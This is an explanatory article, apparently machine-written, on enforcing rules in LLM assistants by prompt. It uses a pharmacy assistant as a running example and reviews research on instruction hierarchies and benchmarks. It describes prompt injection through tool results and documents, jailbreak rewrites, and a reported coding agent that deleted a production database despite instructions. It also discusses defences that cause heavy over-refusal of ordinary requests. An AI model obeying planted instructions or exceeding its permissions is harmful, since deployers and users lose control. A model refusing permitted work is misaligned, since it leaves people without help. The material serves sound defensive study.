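# Enforcing output-format, safety and privacy rules in LLM assistants through prompting alone

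## What it means to enforce a rule by prompt

Enforcing a rule by prompt means writing the rule in ordinary language and placing it in the input of a large language model (LLM), so that the model's answers conform to it. An LLM is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most companies that offer an assistant built on an LLM did not train the model, but pay a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to it. The input text is what these companies control most directly, so they use it to state their requirements, such as which format to answer in, which requests to refuse and what information not to reveal.

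Controlling a model through prompts alone is fairly new. In *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe how researchers first trained a separate model for each task, then fine-tuned one general model (trained it further on examples of the task at hand), and only with the largest models began to switch between tasks by changing just the prompt.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts such an assistant on its website and sets three rules. First, every answer must be in JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields that other programs can read, with exactly three fields: `reply`, the text the customer sees; `product`, the medicine in question; and `handover`, true or false, which determines whether the website connects the customer to a pharmacist. Second, the assistant must give no dosing advice beyond what is on the label. Third, it must never pass one customer's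 details to another.

### What the model receives

The pharmacy's rules go into the system prompt, the text a deployer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Vendors use different terms. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, "system" messages come only from OpenAI, and deployers write "developer" messages. Anthropic calls deployers "operators" and expects them to give instructions mostly through the system prompt. It gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake a remark about storms for a forecast of delays.

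In the model's input, the customer's messages and the assistant's earlier answers follow the system prompt. The input may also contain documents, such as the leaflet for a medicine, and tool results. A tool is a program the model can call. The deployer lists the available tools in the prompt and describes what each one does. When a customer asks whether her order is ready, the model generates a request to the order database instead of an answer. The pharmacy's software runs the lookup and appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model generates an answer for the customer.

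A pharmacy's assistant can receive the pharmacy's rules, a customer's message, a leaflet and a database record in a single input. Developers train their models to give these sources different weight, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information rather than as commands it must obey.

Format, safety and privacy rules usually share the system prompt with a lot of other text. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, sorted the text of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors by function. They put 58% of the words under tools and procedures, 12% under format and style, 5% under safety policy and 2% under legal matters. These shares are rough because most of the prompts are leaks or reconstructions, and the sorting program's label matched the reference label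 on only 35 of 48 sample passages.

Ordinary deployers seem to write shorter prompts than the big vendors. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines a survey of deployed agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools) with 20 detailed case studies. It found that 52% of the surveyed agents used prompts under 500 tokens, while a few prompts exceeded 10,000. The long prompts typically belonged to agents that, like the pharmacy's, face outside customers and need many guardrails.

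### Why the model stays frozen

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Fine-tuning changes them. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change, so that a deployer can alter only its input. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, write the situation as

*y* = *M*(*p*, *x*)

where *M* is the frozen model, *p* the system prompt, *x* the input for the case at hand and *y* the output. In the pharmacy's case *x* comes from customers, leaflets and the database, and the pharmacy gets to choose *p*. The notation hides one complication. Assistants commonly pick each token by a weighted lottery, so the same *p* and *x* can produce a different *y* on a second run.

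Deployers often can't fine-tune a model themselves because they have no access to its weights. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production*, 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, and 14 did no fine-tuning. The sample is small, but it is consistent with what developers offer. Some developers fine-tune models for customers without handing over the weights. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, listed several Gemini models that Google let customers fine-tune, while Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

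OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, according to *Deprecations*, its running list of retirements. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job.

Deployers can avoid this by using open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they don't need their own hardware to fine-tune them. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026) announced the addition of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 to the models that Amazon's cloud customers can fine-tune on their own data, which include the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. So for some deployers, using a frozen model is a choice. But switching would mean giving up the closed models, which most of the interviewed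 teams picked because they performed best in the teams' own tests.

They would also need training data. Dong and colleagues note that many practitioners cannot feasibly assemble suitable examples for their own domain. The pharmacy would want a large set of conversations with a correct answer to each, including the rare, awkward ones where a rule is most likely to fail. Real conversations contain customers' health details, so collecting them raises its own privacy problem.

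Rules change over time. Patsakis and colleagues compared 12 dated versions of the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for the Sonnet models in its chat product. On average, each new version added or removed a total of 1,319 words, in documents that recently ran to about 3,000. A deployer can edit a prompt in an afternoon. Retraining takes longer, and teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* complained that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and must be repeated when the underlying model version changes. Prompts may also need rework when the model changes. Some teams kept old models running because their prompts had been adapted to the quirks of one version and a newer model broke the workflow.

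### Format, safety and privacy rules

A format rule governs the shape of the answer. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), an experimental study of how such instructions alter a model's computation, used several one-line examples: always respond in JSON with the keys "answer" and "explanation", respond only in bullet points, and limit every response to exactly three sentences. Deployers often need format rules because another program reads the output and will fail if a bracket is missing.

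A program can check most of them. For the pharmacy, it would parse the answer as JSON and confirm that it has exactly the three fields and that `handover` is true or false, with the same result every time. The three-sentence rule is a little harder to check, since someone has to decide whether the full stop in "Dr. Patel" ends a sentence. An answer can also pass the check with the wrong medicine in the `product` field, because the rule covers only the format.

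Applying a safety rule requires judgement about what is harmful. Another example in *The System Prompt Illusion* is an instruction to always refuse requests related to violence, hacking or illegal activities. Read literally, it covers a nurse who asks how to recognise the injuries of a beaten patient, and few deployers would want the model to refuse that request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues more generally that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and value judgements, and that making a model more intelligent does not settle the question.

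Some safety rules can be made concrete. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a program can apply, with an instruction to prevent hateful speech, which a program cannot apply without some model of what hatefulness is. The pharmacy's dosing rule is closer to the hateful-speech instruction. Suppose the label allows three tablets a day and a customer asks about taking a fourth. Repeating the limit is fine, but telling him that a man of his weight can take four breaks the rule. Two pharmacists might disagree on whether "some people do need a higher dose, so ask your doctor" is dosing advice.

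Whether an answer breaks a privacy rule can depend on who receives it. An assistant can tell Ms Okafor that her blood pressure tablets are ready, but telling her neighbour would be a violation. A checker therefore has to know who is in the conversation, whose record the answer draws on, and whether Ms Okafor has authorised anyone else to collect for her. The answer contains little of this information. Even "yes" can be a violation if the neighbour has asked whether Ms Okafor's blood pressure tablets are ready.

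Some privacy rules are easier. Baracaldo gives the example of removing social security numbers and names, which can largely be done by matching text patterns. Such a rule protects privacy but is checked much like a format rule. It would be too broad for the pharmacy, which has to use its customers' names when it talks to them.

### What counts as prompting alone

*From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting for text generation, treats prompting as control at the input and sets it apart from fine-tuning and from interventions in decoding, the step where the model picks each token. Prompting alone, in that sense, leaves the pharmacy with four kinds of text to add:

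- Instructions, such as the three rules themselves, with or without reasons and definitions.
- Worked examples, which pair a customer's question with an answer that obeys the rules, or show a bad answer with a note on what is wrong with it.
- Reminders around the user's message. The pharmacy's software can put a sentence before or after whatever the customer types, so that the rules appear close to the request as well as at the top.
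- Requests that the model check itself, for instance by comparing a draft with the three rules and correcting it before it gives the final answer.

A rule can be enforced by prompt whether a person writes the wording or a program finds it by trying many versions and measuring the results. The product is a piece of text either way.

Three common measures fall outside prompt-only enforcement but matter here as comparisons. An output filter is a separate check on the finished answer that can block or replace it. Constrained decoding blocks, at each generation step, every token that would break a formal grammar, such as JSON's. Retraining, including fine-tuning, changes the model's weights.

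Asking a model to review its own draft still counts as prompting if the pharmacy sends the customer whatever the model produces after the review. If the pharmacy's code instead sends the draft to a second model and withholds it when that model finds a problem, the code is an output filter, even though a prompt tells the second model what to look for.

### Fewer violations and no violations

A prompt can make violations rarer, but that is different from guaranteeing that there are none. The two are easy to confuse when a test run finds no violations. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a paper on building agents, describes compliance with a rule in the prompt as "a probabilistic outcome". It contrasts this with an ordinary program loop, which runs the correct number of times because the programming language guarantees it.

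In a hypothetical case, if the pharmacy's prompt cuts violations of the dosing rule from one answer in 50 to one in 1,000, and the assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, the pharmacy should still expect about two violations daily. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day with none is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%, so there would be violations on most days despite the large improvement.

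Baracaldo calls enforcement "hard" when code applies the rule, because no one can override code by arguing with it. "Soft" enforcement depends on a model's judgement, so it can fail on any given occasion.

Every rule enforced by prompting alone is soft. The pharmacy could let its order lookup return any customer's record and write in the system prompt that the model must not share a record with anyone but that customer. A hard alternative is to program the lookup to return only the record of the customer who has logged in. The lookup then never brings Ms Okafor's record into her neighbour's conversation, so the model cannot leak it there.

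The difference matters most where a single failure does serious harm. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told to change nothing, and argues that ordinary access controls were the proper safeguard. Dong and colleagues, who study how to find better prompts, also say that a prompt does not replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions. They add that a prompt that stays within every limit on a test set is not guaranteed to do so on other inputs.

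Training a rule into a model's weights does not guarantee that the model will follow it either. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow its written specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation that comes up in use.

For some rules, soft enforcement is the only option available. No existing program can recognise, in every possible phrasing, whether an answer goes beyond the label, so a model has to judge that, either the one that writes the answer or another that reviews it. Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement for rules this fuzzy, but she objects to relying on a prompt when the rule is concrete and code could have enforced it.

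## How a written instruction affects the model's output

A rule in the system prompt changes how likely the model is to give each possible answer. It doesn't make any answer impossible, which is why prompting is soft enforcement.

### From a rule to a probability

To generate a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

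*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token keeps some probability, however small. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product over its tokens:

*P*(*y* | *p*, *x*) = Πₜ *P*(*y*ₜ | *p*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The system prompt *p* appears only to the right of the bar, as part of the text that the model conditions on. Editing the prompt changes the token scores, but only constrained decoding sets a token's probability to zero.

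In a made-up example, the model's answer to the pharmacy customer who asks about a fourth tablet begins with "Yes" 30% of the time without the dosing rule and 1% of the time with it. When sampling does select "Yes", the model computes the next token from text that includes that word. The most likely continuation is then permission to take the tablet, even though the rule against it is still in the input.

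A deployer can often set the model to pick the most likely token every time. This removes most of the randomness, but the customer's wording still affects which token is most likely, and a differently phrased question may make it "Yes".

The rule also reaches the model as part of the same input as everything else, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe as one continuous stream of tokens. Special markers show where the text of each role (system, user, tool and so on) begins, but the markers are tokens too. No separate mechanism gives the text after a system marker more influence on the output.

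In *SYSBENCH*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relabelled system prompts as user messages in three open-weight models to test how much the role marker matters. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when computing the next one. The share of attention on the relabelled text changed by about 1% or less. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, but the result fits their conclusion that a system prompt's influence depends mostly on the training data.

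Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, that models learn precedence rather than having it programmed in directly. They found that the published input template for DeepSeek R1 put the system prompt at the front of the conversation with no marker to identify it.

### Training the instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), they ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and trained a model to respect that order. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added developer messages, which rank between system and user messages. The pharmacy's rules would go in a developer message.

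Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, define the order as a procedure. It starts with *B*₀, the set of all possible answers, and goes down the roles from the highest. If *C*ᵢ is the set of answers that role *i*'s instructions allow, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

A customer who asks the pharmacy for a reply in Spanish should get one, since an answer can be in Spanish and in the required JSON. If he asks for plain text without JSON, no answer can satisfy both him and the pharmacy, so the pharmacy's rule takes priority. If he made both requests at once, the formula, read literally, would discard the request for Spanish too. The accompanying text gives a more sensible rule, under which the model ignores only the instructions that conflict.

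Guo and colleagues trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, the answers are scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each training task consists of a higher-ranked instruction (such as "Output must be valid JSON"), an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that grades the answer. A second model writes a conflicting message for the slot, tests it on the model in training, checks whether the grader reports a violation, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts.

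The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure usually means the model followed the wrong instruction. But a model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password, so some tasks contain harmless requests that merely look forbidden, and the grader counts refusing them as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score on tests for over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

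With the full training set, GPT-5-Mini kept the higher-ranked rule in 94.1% of conflicts on average across 16 test sets, up from 84.1%. The figure rose from 83% to 95% for conflicts between developer and user, which matter to the pharmacy, but stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical chat questions dropping from 71% to 66%.

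*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about how the instructions relate before it carries out the task. In the training data, another model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. *HIPO* (2026) treats the problem as constrained reinforcement learning and trains on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts, some compatible and some conflicting.

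*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of authority. Text from documents and tools is at the lowest level and has no authority to instruct the model. Of the training examples whose conflict doesn't involve such text, 70% still include harmless reference text, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the presence of a document as a sign of attack.

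Mu and colleagues showed how much the training data matters. They collected 1,850 system prompts from real assistants and generated about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. Fine-tuning small open-weight models on a data mixture that included good answers to these messages brought modest gains. Adding direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, brought large gains on some benchmarks. After both steps, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with its hierarchy methods.

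The same prompt can influence the output of two models to quite different degrees. The degree depends on how the developer trained the model, which a deployer working with a frozen model cannot change.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposed format rules, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They made two cases from each combination, swapping which rule went in the system prompt and which in the user's message, for 1,200 cases in total. A program checked which rule each answer followed.

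When given only one rule, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the system prompt's rule conflicted with another, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts. Telling GPT-4o to always follow the system prompt's rule raised the rate at which it did so from 47.0% to 63.8% on short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer, more natural ones.

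All six models also tended to produce lowercase rather than capitals and more sentences rather than fewer, whichever rule was in the system prompt. A deployer whose rule matches one of these tendencies could easily mistake the tendency for an effect of the rule.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. GPT 5.4 followed it in 98.3%, and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. On comparable tasks without a conflict, the average success rate was 96.6%. The two studies tested different rules, so better training explains only part of the gap between their results.

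Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. The model followed limits on topic and opinion in 93.8% of cases, limits on which tools it may call in 71.0%, and a ban on all tool calls in 53.2%. A deployer who wants no tool calls can instead give the model no tools.

McCauley and colleagues also tested the same rules in three wordings. The plain version stated the rule. A firmer version added clauses such as one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give. The table shows how often models complied when a user asked them outright to break the rule.

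| Model | Plain rule | Firmer rule | Firmer rule with scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Firmer wording helped most models substantially. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret, because a model that followed the original rule but refused in its own words, not the scripted ones, counted as a failure. The drop may only mean that requiring a scripted refusal gave models another rule they could break.

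Users can also unintentionally conflict with a rule. In one test, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Compliance was 83.1% for indirect requests like this and 85.8% for outright ones, averaged over the plain and firmer wordings. The difference was larger for Grok 4.20, at 86.3% for indirect requests and 96.3% for outright ones.

When a tool result contained the conflicting instruction and the model was supposed to follow the user's request instead, average compliance fell to 69.6%. A detailed warning in the system prompt about instructions in tool results raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. Deployers can't assume that a warning that worked on one model will work on another.

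### Role confusion

One reason for such failures may be that models infer who wrote a text partly from how it sounds. Geng and colleagues found a hint of this when they put both conflicting rules in the user's message and attributed one to a large majority of experts and the other to a minority. Among answers that satisfied exactly one rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the majority's rule 62.0% of the time, whereas it had followed the system prompt's rule only 23.6% of the time. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn about social authority from the text they first train on, but learn about system and user roles only later.

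Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

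Next they applied the probe to user messages from 200 real conversations, in each of four open-weight models. When the messages were wrapped in tool markers, and so should have been classified as tool text, the probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role no more than 20%. In a case study of one conversation about gardening, removing all the markers only reduced how strongly the model's reasoning registered as reasoning from 85% to 83%.

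The confusion also predicted whether the model carried out a command planted in a web page. In 1,000 trials, it did so 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when the command scored highest.

Tokens also registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the input, and adding system markers did not change this. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long system prompts lose priority. Even so, Guo and colleagues found that repeating a rule after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust, though slightly less capable. Once they had trained the model on the hierarchy, extra safeguards of this kind brought little further benefit and sometimes did harm.

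Ye and colleagues may overstate their case when they conclude that models which resist planted instructions have mostly memorised known attacks. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted essentially every instruction in a tool result, even though most asked for things that are harmless in themselves, such as a different language. The model could still have learned to recognise how planted instructions are usually phrased. The probe requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it to settle the question for a closed model like Claude.

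### Many rules at once

Rules can also fail when nobody is challenging them. Suppose a prompt contains ten rules and the model keeps each one in 98% of replies. If the failures are independent, the share of replies that keep all ten is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one reply in five breaks at least one rule. With twenty rules the share falls to about 67%.

Failures tend to occur together, so independence is only an approximation. A pharmacy reply that abandons JSON loses all three fields, and an awkward question can make several rules harder to follow. With ten rules each followed 98% of the time, the share of clean replies could range from 80%, if no reply broke more than one rule, to 98%, if all the failures fell in the same replies. The 82% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case.

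Failures to follow instructions can cluster strongly in particular tasks. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored coding assistants on about 33 separate checks per task, drawn from system prompts, project files and other sources of instructions. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of the checks on average but passed all of them in only 28.1% of tasks. If failures were independent, that share would have been below 1%.

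Another problem with the calculation is that the 98% may not hold as the prompt grows. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text". All the models they tested did reasonably well with a few rules, but pass rates fell towards zero as the number rose, even though the user's messages didn't conflict with the rules and the conversations weren't long. The models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may handle more rules. Still, multiplying success rates from tests of one rule at a time could greatly overestimate how often a model follows them all. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 such checkable rules on average.

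Asking a model to check its own work doesn't reliably improve compliance. Mu and colleagues gave answers back to their fine-tuned models and told them to edit the answers to fit the system prompt better, with mixed results. Ding and colleagues had more success when they told models exactly which checks they had failed, though this requires something outside the model to find the failures first. On a set of partly failed tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of full compliance rose from 23.5% to 35.3%.

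### Long conversations

Failures to follow instructions also accumulate over the turns of a conversation. Qin and colleagues wrote 500 system prompts based on real ones, each with a conversation of five user messages, and tested 16 models from 2024 or earlier. About a fifth of the messages conflicted with the system prompt. GPT-4o satisfied 87.1% of the individual rules, and 76.4% of its replies satisfied every rule that applied.

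In conversations where each question built on earlier ones, GPT-4o's first reply was free of violations 84.8% of the time, but all five replies were free of violations in only 33.7% of conversations. Much of this drop would occur even if later replies were as reliable as the first, since five independent replies at 84.8% would all be free of violations about 44% of the time. When the five questions were unrelated, the first reply was free of violations in 77.8% of conversations and all five were in 26.4%, close to the 28.5% expected for independent replies. Compliance seems to have declined noticeably during a conversation only when the questions depended on each other.

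Earlier mistakes probably account for some of that weakening. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's previous replies with correct ones, its later replies improved, mainly in the connected conversations. This is expected of a model that conditions on its own earlier text, because a reply that breaks a rule becomes an example for the next. The share of attention on the system prompt also shrank as conversations went on.

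Ding and colleagues likewise found that full compliance was generally rarer in longer interactions, although longer tasks may also be harder. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception and held up well as the number of turns grew.

### Instructions in reference text

Documents often contain phrases that look like instructions but aren't meant for the model. A medicine leaflet might still contain an editor's note to shorten the second paragraph. If a customer asks for a translation of the leaflet, the assistant should translate the note with the rest of the text and not shorten the paragraph.

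*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built around such leftovers. Each case has one real instruction, such as to translate or polish a text, and three stray instructions hidden in the text as comments, to-do notes or forwarded messages. The model passes only if it does the task correctly, keeps the right format and ignores all three stray instructions.

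Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues think that larger models overinterpret the text and treat stray remarks as requests. Switching reasoning on hurt performance in the small and medium-sized models of conventional design, but improved it in the three mixture-of-experts models, where only part of the network is active for each token. The leading closed models generally scored higher, so the decline with size doesn't hold for all models, but none of them was fully robust.

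To see what changes with size, the researchers took 131 answers in which the largest Qwen3 model had failed completely and measured their perplexity under smaller models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability per token. The margin is the perplexity of the bad answers divided by that of correct ones, and a margin above 1 means that the model still assigns the correct answers higher probability per token. The margin shrank from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the one with 32 billion parameters.

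This fits the idea that bad answers become more likely relative to correct ones as models grow. But a Qwen model wrote the bad answers and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones, so the result may partly reflect larger Qwen models' greater familiarity with the style of their own model family.

Reinforcement learning on 2,000 cases partly fixed the problem. It raised the pass rate of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.0% to 75.5% when the real instruction was in the system prompt, and the model's scores on general tests of instruction-following held steady. The trained model still failed about a quarter of the cases, even though nobody had written the texts to mislead it.

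## How compliance is measured

Suppose the pharmacy asks its assistant 500 dosing questions and 2% of the answers break the dosing rule. The model might break the rule just as rarely without the prompt, so this figure doesn't show whether the prompt helps. It also doesn't show how many customers with harmless questions the assistant turned away, or whether the next 500 questions would give a similar result.

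### Baselines

Testers have to compare a prompt with a baseline to show that it has an effect, and the choice of baseline determines which effect the comparison isolates.

| Baseline | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | Everything the prompt adds to the model's own training |
| A minimal prompt, with one plain sentence per rule | The effect of further wording, reasons and examples |
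| A careful hand-written prompt | What an automatic search adds to a competent person's work |
| The same model after fine-tuning, or with an output filter | What the deployer gives up by relying on prompting alone |

Some baselines are nearly useless for some rules. Without a prompt, a model has no information that the pharmacy wants JSON with a field called `handover`, so it breaks the format rule every time, and even a poor prompt looks like a great success. The minimal prompt is a fairer comparison for that rule. Safety rules often have the opposite problem, because the baseline already complies almost every time. In a chatbot test by Dong and colleagues, the assistant failed to refuse only 0.8% of harmful requests (one in 128) with its initial prompt, so rewriting the prompt could not show much improvement.

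*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to make it break rules such as a limit on transfers. The agent carried out a forbidden action in 98.5% of hostile cases without the rules in its prompt, and in 14.8% with them. A separately trained guard model, which checked the actions proposed by an agent that had not seen the rules, let violations through in 8.2%.

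The 98.5% is high by design because Shang and colleagues built the hostile cases from actions that an agent without the rules had proposed, keeping only those that broke a rule. The fall to 14.8% therefore measures the prompt's effect on requests already known to cause trouble. Ordinary customers' requests would cause far less trouble.

Tests with hostile inputs need a baseline too, since a model may give a harmful answer to a plain request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attack techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, so the attacks added 7.6 percentage points. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the rewritten requests.

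### What to count

The basic measure is each rule's violation rate, which depends on which replies are included in the denominator. If the pharmacy's assistant gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them about dosing, and breaks the dosing rule in ten, the violation rate is 0.1% of all answers but 5% of those where the rule applied. The lower figure is useful for predicting the number of incidents, while the higher one is better for comparing prompts.

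A tester also needs the share of replies that follow every rule at once, which can be much lower than the rate for any single rule. Neither figure is enough to measure safety. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", and an assistant that refuses every request likewise never gives a harmful answer.

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six small open models. One of them, Self-Defend, has the model examine the intent of a request before answering. On Mistral 7B it cut the share of unsafe requests that the model accepted from 28% to 1%, which made it the best defence for that model by safety score alone. But the model then refused 80.8% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous, up from 0.4%, and 67.7% of ordinary user questions, up from 2.0%. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 55% to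 1%.

An evaluation should therefore report over-refusal and task quality alongside every safety score. For the pharmacy, task quality might be the share of questions about opening hours, orders and labels that the assistant answers correctly. A long prompt or a self-check also adds expense and delay to every reply. In the same tests, SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a request through several rounds, raised delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B.

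### Common test sets

AdvBench is a set of 520 direct requests for harmful help, such as with identity theft. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found it repetitive and full of words that make the harmful intent obvious. Over 45% of its items were nearly identical to another item. By a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, gave a usable harmful answer to 3.9% of the requests on average. AdvBench is now too easy to distinguish between leading models, but deployers can still use it to check whether a new prompt has caused a sudden rise in failures.

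XSTest tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *XSTest* (2023) attributes over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular words. The set has become fairly easy. Even the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of them from 2024, fully refused only 0.4% to 8.0% of the safe prompts without an added defence.

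*OR-Bench* (2024) generates such harmless but suspicious-looking prompts automatically, so its set is much larger, at about 80,000. One of its examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Health-ORSC-Bench* is closer to the pharmacy's needs, with 31,920 harmless prompts on health topics. Models tuned for safety frequently refused up to 80% of the hardest ones.

Measured compliance depends heavily on the choice of test set. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier work in which the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal tests.

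The usual test for format rules is IFEval. According to *LIFT* (2026), it has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements that a program can check. The score per instruction is the share of individual requirements met, and the score per prompt is the share of replies that meet all of theirs. Each has a strict version and a loose one that allows small deviations in formatting, which makes four scores in total. The pharmacy needs the strict score per prompt, because a friendly sentence before the JSON would make its website fail. Papers don't always report that score separately. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, gives the average of all four.

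Leading models now pass most of IFEval, partly because developers have trained them on similar tasks. IFBench, a newer set of 300 prompts, uses types of requirement that training sets modelled on IFEval don't cover. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) counts 58 types in IFBench and 25 in IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of requirements and did worse on unfamiliar ones. It also acknowledges that requirements chosen because a program can check them may be contrived.

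None of these sets contains the pharmacy's own rules, and few safety tests resemble its conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use single exchanges, so they would miss any failure that develops over several turns. A deployer can use public sets to choose a model, but still has to write test cases for its own prompt.

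### Scoring the replies

Programs are the cheapest and most consistent scorers for rules that can be written as code, but they are easily misapplied to less precise rules. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, for instance, include refusal scores from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Such a program can miss an unusually worded refusal and may count an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology.

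People can judge meaning, but they are slow and don't always agree. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 replies. Reliability between reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 for how far it presented the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for how much practical help it gave. A single person labelled the other 819 replies in the human-labelled set.

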